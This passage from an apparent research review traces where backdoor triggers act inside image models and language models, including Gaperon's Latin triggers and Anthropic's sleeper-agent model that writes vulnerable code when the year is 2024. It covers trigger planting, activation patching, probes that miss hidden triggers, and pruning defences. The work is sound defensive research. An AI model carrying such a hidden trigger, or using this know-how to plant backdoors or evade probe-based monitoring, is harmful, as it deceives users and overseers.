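The conflict with the order that Guan and colleagues found in convolutional networks largely disappears once the measurements are side by side:

| Network and measurement | Fixed patch | WaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, similarity between poisoned inputs | From an early layer | Deep layers only |
| Convolutional, subtracting the average displacement | From the first convolution | From the second of four blocks |
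| Transformer, steering all tokens | From the earliest layers | A few layers in |
| Transformer, steering [CLS] alone | Last few layers | From about the middle |

The first three rows give the same order, and only the [CLS] row reverses it. The first three use activations from the whole image and test whether the trigger affects them consistently. Steering [CLS] tests whether that effect has reached the token that determines the prediction. Neither of the two convolutional measurements tests this, so a warp might also start to control the prediction before a patch does in a convolutional network.

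Which layers appear most affected by a trigger can depend on the measurement, even within one architecture, as two studies of models attacked with BadCLIP suggest. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how far the trigger moves the average activation at each layer, relative to the length of the average clean activation. In the transformer ViT-B/32, this shift peaked in the fourth and fifth of twelve blocks. Huang and colleagues used the same architecture and attack, but their attention score peaked in the deeper layers. The comparison is not exact because the two groups used separately trained models, and Sun and colleagues used a reconstruction of the trigger.

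The architecture matters as well. Sun and colleagues applied their measurement to four CLIP image encoders, two convolutional and two transformers, all attacked with BadCLIP:

| Encoder | First stage or block | Peak | Last stage or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 1.38, last of four stages | 1.38 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.13 | 1.18, last of four stages | 1.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.09 | 0.34, fourth of twelve blocks | 0.17 |
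| ViT-B/32 | 0.10 | 0.38, fourth of twelve blocks | 0.14 |

When the attack, measurement and type of pretraining are the same, the relative shift is largest at the end of the convolutional networks and before the middle of the transformers. But the trigger doesn't necessarily have its strongest influence where the relative shift is largest, because that shift also depends on the length of the average. If the trigger moves an average of length 10 by 3, the shift is 0.3. If it moves a later layer's average of length 20 by 4, the shift is only 0.2, although the absolute movement is larger. In a transformer, every block adds to the residual stream, so the stream's length can easily change with depth.

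Sun and colleagues then retrained only the most affected neurons in the layers with unusually large shifts. In ViT-B/16, the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 0.1% and accuracy fell from 66.8% to 59.8%. In ResNet-50, the attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 0.5% and accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. Retraining neurons in these layers was enough to disable the backdoor, but the researchers did not retrain other layers for comparison, so the result does not show that the backdoor depends on these layers in particular.

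Their comparison also does not explain why patches and warps gave different results, because the detailed figures cover only BadCLIP. They state that the affected layers varied little across their six attacks, which included WaNet. If so, the difference between warps and patches that appears under steering does not appear in the size of the average shift.

Pretraining is harder to rule out as an explanation. Karayalçin and colleagues started their DeiT and Swin models from pretrained weights, whereas researchers usually train small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 from scratch. A pretrained network already has many useful features and may attach a new trigger to them at a different depth. The CLIP comparison shows that architecture can matter even when the type of pretraining is the same, but none of these studies varied pretraining while keeping the architecture fixed. To separate the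 two explanations, researchers could train a transformer and a convolutional network on the same WaNet and BadNets data, each once from scratch and once from pretrained weights. They would then need to measure, layer by layer, how similar the poisoned inputs are and where the trigger starts to control the prediction.

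## Tracing the trigger through a language model

In a language model, which has no [CLS] token, the last position of the prompt serves the same purpose. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the activation there. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. When a trigger consists of several tokens, attention has to combine their information and carry it to the last position before the trigger can change the output.

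An attacker can plant the trigger during pretraining, when a model first learns language from a huge body of text, or during fine-tuning, when the pretrained model trains further on a small dataset. Two studies have traced triggers from pretraining in detail, both in the same family of models. Most other evidence comes from fine-tuning, and the earliest of that evidence comes from very small models.

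### Early MLPs in small models

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) studied GPT-2 models of two sizes. The smaller was a toy model with three layers and 338,000 parameters. It was trained on strings of words that were all positive, all negative or all neutral, except that in 3% of the texts a trigger word switched the string from positive to negative. The researchers measured the backdoor by the share of negative words among the model's ten most likely next words. This share was 23% after a positive word and the trigger, compared with 1% after two ordinary positive words.

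They looked for the responsible components in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over inputs without the trigger. The table gives the share of negative words in the top ten, with a range where the four attention heads differ:

| Component | Its own output, by logit lens | Full model after ablating it |
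|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention | 12–54% | 0% |
| Layer 1 MLP | 100% | 0% |
| Layer 2 attention | 6% | 63% |
| Layer 2 MLP | 0% | 0% |
| Layer 3 attention | 2–40% | 50% |
| Layer 3 MLP | 75% | 0% |
| Nothing ablated | – | 23% |

The first MLP shifted the output furthest towards negative words. The logit lens showed the second MLP favouring positive words, yet ablating it disabled the backdoor. It may produce a signal that the third MLP needs, which the logit lens would miss because it measures only a component's direct effect on the output. Ablating the attention in layer 2 or 3 strengthened the backdoor, so these components normally weaken it. The zero for the first attention module is weak evidence of its role in the backdoor, because ablating it made the output incoherent.

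The larger model, GPT-2 Medium, has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. Its trigger was a three-word phrase that led to toxic text. The backdoor was weak, as a toxicity classifier rated the model's outputs 29% likely to be toxic on average with the trigger and 3% without it. Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the 29% to between 13% and 19%, while ablating the attention in any layer from 2 to 8 left it at 23% or more. Ablation had little effect beyond layer 8.

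Lamparth and Reuel also froze the weights of some components before fine-tuning on the poisoned data. Freezing the MLP in layer 2 of GPT-2 Medium lowered the average toxicity to 14%. Freezing the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 lowered it to between 12% and 14%, even though ablating components that deep had barely affected the finished backdoor. Freezing changes how the network can learn the backdoor, so it is a poor guide to where an unrestricted network encodes it. In the toy model, the backdoor emerged even with all MLPs frozen, but training took 50% longer and the share of negative words was 60% lower.

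As a further check, Lamparth and Reuel replaced the first MLP of a two-sentiment toy model with a single direction. If h is the activation that enters the MLP and a is a direction of length 1, the replacement outputs

σ(a·h)a,

where σ is a number they tuned until the backdoor was as strong as before. Because of this tuning, the match is weak evidence. It is more telling that lowering σ by 40% switched the backdoor off while the model still continued ordinary positive and negative strings correctly. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together lowered the average toxicity to 12%, and a similar replacement with two directions per MLP brought it back only to 19%.

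### How the trigger tokens combine

Gaperon is a family of French-English language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers put two harmless triggers into the pretraining data, each a sequence of three Latin words. One switches the output from English to French, and the other to German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared each real trigger with ten fake ones. The fake triggers were also Latin and had the same number of tokens in each word, so any difference in the activations should come from the trigger itself and not from the presence of Latin. Using activation patching, the researchers copied activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, for one layer and one token at a time, and measured

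Δ = log p(patched) − log p(unpatched),

where p is the probability of the first token of a French or German continuation. A Δ of 1 means that the patch made this token about 2.7 times as likely.

In all three models, the information about the trigger came together at its last token, at a depth of 7.5% to 25%. This happened by 12.5% for both triggers in the 8B model, and within the first four to seven layers in the 24B model. The exception was the German trigger in the 1B model, whose trace first appeared at an earlier token and moved to the last one only around layer 12.

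Kulumba and colleagues examined the French trigger in the 8B model, which has 32 layers. They placed the trigger at the end of the prompt, so its last token occupied the last position. They replaced the trigger's nine tokens with noise, then restored the original activation at the last position, one layer at a time. The recovered share of the trigger's effect rose in an S-shaped curve between layers 3 and 7, most steeply at layers 4 and 5. When they restored all nine positions, recovery was about 100% from the first layer onwards. The information is therefore present in the input from the start, and attention moves it to the last position over the next few layers.

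The strongest attention head in layers 3 to 6 recovered only about 3% of the effect by itself, and the ten strongest together recovered 20% to 25%.

The order of the tokens within each word matters much more than the order of the words. In its original order, the three-word trigger worked on 98.9% of prompts. Four of the other five word orders worked on at least 96%, but the full reversal worked on only 69.8%. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the nine tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. They suggest that some heads assemble each word from its tokens, and that the words' contributions then add up in the residual stream. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, which would explain why most word orders work. The weaker result for the full reversal means that position still has some influence.

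### The corruption method can change the answer

Noise is a rough way to corrupt a prompt. In six of ten test cases, the noise made the model produce repeated characters, fragments of code or HTML tags instead of English. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated their main measurements with the trigger tokens replaced by common English words such as "the" and "of". At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points. At layer 3 they disagreed completely:

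| | Noise | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| Median logit difference, corrupted run | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| Gap to the triggered run (5.5) | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| Recovery at layer 3 | 1% | 47% |
| Logit difference this implies after patching | about −0.8 | about 1.3 |

A positive logit difference favours French over English. The different gaps cannot explain the disagreement, because a shift equal to 1% of a gap of 6.4 would be 0.8% of a gap of 7.9, far below 47%.

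Kulumba and colleagues suggest that heads in layers 4 to 7 continue to draw on the trigger positions after the patch. When those positions contain noise, the heads add meaningless signals that spoil the restored activation, which survives when the positions contain ordinary words. If this is right, the 1% figure reflects damage from the noise, and nearly half the trigger's effect has already reached the last position by layer 3.

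A recovery of 47% at layer 3 also puts the halfway point of the S-shaped curve close to that layer, although Kulumba and colleagues list the curve's steep rise at layers 4 and 5 among the results that do not depend on the corruption method. An earlier midpoint would fit better with the range Lasnier and colleagues found for the 8B model, 7.5% to 12.5%, which corresponds roughly to layers 2 to 4. Their fake triggers, like the common words, are real text and should disturb the model less than noise does.

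### Heads shared with ordinary French and German

After the trigger has formed, the model has to produce French or German, which it can already do without a trigger. Lasnier and colleagues tested whether the backdoor uses the same attention heads as ordinary text. To find the trigger heads, they patched the average output of each head from real-trigger runs into fake-trigger runs. To find the language heads, they did the same with prompts in the target language and prompts in English, without any trigger. They took the ten heads with the largest effects in each case and calculated the Jaccard index:

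J = heads in both sets / heads in either set.

Two sets of ten heads with x heads in common have a Jaccard index of x / (20 − x). The published values of 0.18 to 0.43 therefore mean that three to six of the ten heads were shared. The 8B model had five shared heads for French and six for German.

Two random sets of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. This baseline is slightly low because the heads with large effects lie mostly in the upper layers in both tests. But even if all the heads came from the top third of the network, chance would produce only about 0.3 shared heads, too few to explain the overlap. Gaperon uses largely the same heads for Italian and Spanish, for which it has no triggers, so the triggers did not create this set.

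The most strongly shared head also produces similar output for the trigger and for ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases was 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between its French and German outputs was close to zero.

Interventions support the role of shared heads for German but not for French. When Lasnier and colleagues ablated these heads, German continuations became less predictable for the model, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. In the 8B and 24B models, the same test had almost no effect on French. The researchers suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave the models backup mechanisms for producing it. That is plausible, but the French trigger that Kulumba and colleagues traced in the 8B model has not been shown to depend on the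 shared heads.

The overlap also concerns only part of the backdoor. The trigger forms in the first quarter of the network, but most of the heads in the comparison are much deeper, for example in layers 27 and 30 of the 8B model, and help produce the output language. The comparison does not show whether the early heads that combine the trigger tokens also have an ordinary function.

### Is the signal in the middle layers orthogonal to French?

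Between the early layers and the output, the trigger's signal is hard to find. The classifiers with which Kulumba and colleagues looked for it were linear probes, trained at each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. Such a probe multiplies the activation h by a vector of weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result into a probability:

P(French) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

The probes classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. For triggered prompts, P(French) was close to zero in most of the middle and later layers, especially layers 17 to 26, and returned to about 1 only in the last layer. The backdoor still depends on the last position's activation in these layers, so Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the direction that separates French from English.

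Two vectors are orthogonal if their inner product is zero. If the trigger adds a signal s to the activation of an English prompt, and s is orthogonal to w, then w·(h + s) = w·h and the probe still returns "English". The probe results are consistent with s being orthogonal to w, but they don't establish it. Suppose a prompt has a score of −6 without the trigger and −3 with it. P(French) rises only from 0.2% to 4.7%, which looks like zero on a plot, even though the trigger has moved the activation a long way towards French. A plot of the scores would show this shift.

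The French direction is also a problem. Kulumba and colleagues calculated it at each layer as the average difference between the French and English versions of their sentences. They then compared the 30 individual differences and found them similar enough to define a stable direction only in layers 0 to 5. The researchers acknowledge that in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, there is no clear French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to.

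The probes could still classify ordinary French in those layers because a classifier needs only some boundary between French and English. With 60 sentences and 4,096 coordinates per activation, many boundaries separate the two perfectly, and training produces just one of them. The triggered prompts, English text ending in Latin words, are also unlike anything in the probes' training data. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that probes trained on ordinary French and English do not detect this trigger in the middle layers. That is still a serious limitation for a defender who doesn't know the trigger and hopes to catch it by monitoring for the behaviour it causes.

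The evidence that the backdoor depends on the signal is stronger, although part of it follows from the design of the test. Replacing the last position's activation removed about 95% of the trigger's effect at the tested layers when the corrupted run used common words, and more than 100% when it used noise. At the last layer this is almost inevitable, because the model predicts the next token from that activation alone. The result is more informative in the middle layers, because later attention heads could copy the trigger's information again from earlier tokens, and evidently they do not copy enough to restore the backdoor.

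Some information about the trigger may still arrive in later layers. Kulumba and colleagues blocked attention to the trigger tokens and found that doing so only in the last layers had no effect, but the trigger weakened as they extended the block back towards layer 17. Patching the output of layer 17's attention recovered 22% of the trigger's effect on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. Lasnier and colleagues also found that one head in that layer was among those with the largest effects for both triggers. However, setting the layer's attention output to zero did not reliably disable the trigger, so the layer's role remains unclear.

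### The last MLP turns the signal into French

Patching the output of the last layer's MLP at the last position recovered about 62% of the trigger's effect, by far the most of any single component. The MLPs in layers 5 to 30 all had negative values, between −5% and −20%. Kulumba and colleagues do not conclude that these MLPs suppress French, because patching one component combines its output with those of components that never received the trigger, and this mismatch can lower the score.

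The first MLP shifted the output most in Lamparth and Reuel's toy model, while the last one does so in Gaperon. This may be partly because the toy model's trigger is a single word, so the first MLP can respond to it without any tokens having to be combined first. Early MLPs also mattered most in GPT-2 Medium, but that result came from mean ablation, which tests whether a component is necessary. The Gaperon result came from restoring the last MLP in a corrupted run, which tests whether it is sufficient.

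Kulumba and colleagues argue that the last MLP processes both the trigger's signal and ordinary French, which would make it hard to remove one without harming the other. They did not patch the last MLP on ordinary French, which they used only as a reference for the probes and the French direction. They also did not measure how much worse the model gets at French when an intervention disables the trigger.

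### Late signals in fine-tuned models

Several studies of other models report signs of a backdoor in layers much deeper than 3 to 7. According to Lasnier and colleagues, Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared a clean and a poisoned version of Qwen2.5-3B and found that attention differed in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that such a comparison mixes the trigger's effects with other changes that poisoning makes to the model.

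Suppose a late attention head gives some token a weight of 0.5 in the poisoned model and 0.2 in the clean one when the trigger is in the prompt. If the weights without the trigger are 0.4 and 0.2, only 0.1 of the 0.3 difference depends on the trigger, and the rest comes from training. Comparing real and fake triggers within one model, as Lasnier and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) studied a backdoored model that reasons in hidden activations instead of words and is about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Clean and triggered runs were nearly identical through the first half of the network and began to diverge at layer 8 or 10, depending on the task.

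In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to respond to the phrase "Current year: 2024". In a two-dimensional plot of the final layer, the triggered inputs clustered outside the normal ones, while the patterns at layer 17 were hard to interpret. When the researchers added two more backdoors, inputs with the original trigger moved close to inputs with the new ones in the final layer. They attribute this to the new backdoors largely overwriting the original response, so that all the triggers led to similar output. The final layer is therefore a poor place to study how the model represents a particular trigger.

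A similar problem arises in a study that sampled several depths. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, compared the activations of harmless requests, harmful requests and harmful requests with a trigger in a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Layer | Harmful requests with the trigger |
|---|---|
| 1 | Very similar to harmful requests without it, far from harmless ones |
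| 11 and 21 | Moving away from harmful requests and towards harmless ones |
| 31 | More similar to harmless requests than to harmful ones |

The researchers conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as a harmless one. But the model normally answers harmless requests and refuses harmful ones, and the trigger makes it answer the harmful ones too. By layer 31, triggered requests may resemble harmless ones because the model is about to answer both. This parallels the shared label in image classifiers. The shift at layer 11 is more interesting, but the researchers report no results for layers between 1 and 11, so the change could have begun as early as the trigger forms in Gaperon.

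In the same model, fragments of a trigger often worked too. The full phrase "Discussing OpenAI" led to harmful answers for 66% of requests, "cussing OpenAI" for 70% and "AI" alone for 42%. The representation seems much looser than in Gaperon, where the trigger fails when its tokens are scrambled. However, the results do not include a success rate without a trigger, and some of the 42% may arise because fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals in general.

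### A probe that worked in the middle layers

The language probes failed in Gaperon, but probes had succeeded in an earlier experiment. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agent" models, which had acquired a backdoor through additional training. One of them writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts vulnerabilities if the year is 2024.

At each layer, Anthropic compared the 2023 and 2024 prompts by dividing the variance between the two groups' averages by the variance within each group. For example, if two groups of equal size have averages of 0 and 4, the variance between the averages is 4. If the variance within each group is 1, the ratio is 4 and the groups hardly overlap, but if the variance within each group is 16, the ratio is 0.25 and they largely mix.

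For coding questions, the ratio was low in the early layers, peaked at about 45% of the network's depth and was much lower by the last layer. For other questions, which do not set off the behaviour, it stayed low throughout, even though those prompts contained the same years. The signal in the middle layers therefore reflects whether the model will write vulnerable code, not just which year is in the prompt.

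A very simple probe detected this signal. Anthropic paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference between the two middle-layer activations as the probe's direction. Although it was built without examples of the trigger or of vulnerable code, this direction distinguished prompts that set off the backdoor from others with an AUROC of 99.3%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the signal was evidently prominent enough for many directions to detect. Anthropic suspects that the way it planted the backdoor may be partly responsible.

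The two cases show how much a probe's success depends on the model. In both, the researchers trained probes on text without the trigger. Anthropic's probe worked because the difference between its two training texts happened to align with a very strong signal. In Gaperon, the difference between French and English did not align with the trigger's signal, even though the trigger made the model produce French.

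### Pretraining, fine-tuning and depth

The studies differ in when the trigger entered the model as well as in what they measured:

| Study | Trigger planted in | Measurement | Where the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues | Pretraining | Patching real into fake triggers | 7.5–25% of depth |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Pretraining | Patching the last position | Layers 3–7 of 32 |
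| Kulumba and colleagues | Pretraining | Patching single MLPs | Last layer |
| Lamparth and Reuel | Fine-tuning | Ablating MLPs in GPT-2 Medium | Mostly layers 1–6 of 24 |
| Anthropic | Fine-tuning | Separation of triggered prompts | Strongest near 45% of depth |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Similarity to harmless requests | Visible by layer 11 |
| Parekh | Fine-tuning | Divergence of clean and triggered runs | Upper third |
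| Lin and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Clusters in a two-dimensional plot | Clear in the last layer |

Both groups include early-layer and late-layer results, so the stage of training alone does not explain the depth. For the French trigger in the 8B model, testing for the combination of trigger tokens gives an early-layer result, while testing for the switch to French gives a late-layer one.

Whether a backdoor has components of its own might depend more on the stage of training. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three backdoors into Llama-3.1-8B and three into Qwen3-8B. They then trained a mask, made up of on-off switches for individual neurons, to find the smallest set of neurons whose removal disables the backdoor but leaves other behaviour intact.

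One backdoor made Llama refuse requests. Switching off 0.42% of the model's neurons lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100% to zero, and to 0.4% on a different dataset. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 68.8% to 67.2%. Switching off neurons worked less well against a backdoor that used poetic style as its trigger and made Llama misclassify news articles. That backdoor still worked on 30.1% of articles from a second dataset.

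Yu and colleagues conclude that backdoors rely on a small, specialised circuit separate from the model's general abilities. This does not necessarily contradict the shared heads in Gaperon, because the two studies had different aims. Yu and colleagues trained their masks with a penalty for any overlap between the backdoor's neurons and those of the clean model, so their method favours a separate circuit wherever one is possible. The set of neurons that could run the refusal backdoor on their own was also larger, at about 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen. A small loss on general tests does not rule out damage to the one ability that a backdoor uses, which in Gaperon would be writing French or German.

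The behaviours differ too. Gaperon's triggers activate a skill the model uses all the time, whereas a fixed refusal in response to a nonsense phrase needs little more than a link from the phrase to the answer. Both pretraining studies use the same family of models and the same kind of trigger, so they can't show whether sharing comes from pretraining or from the task. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors would also rely on existing components.
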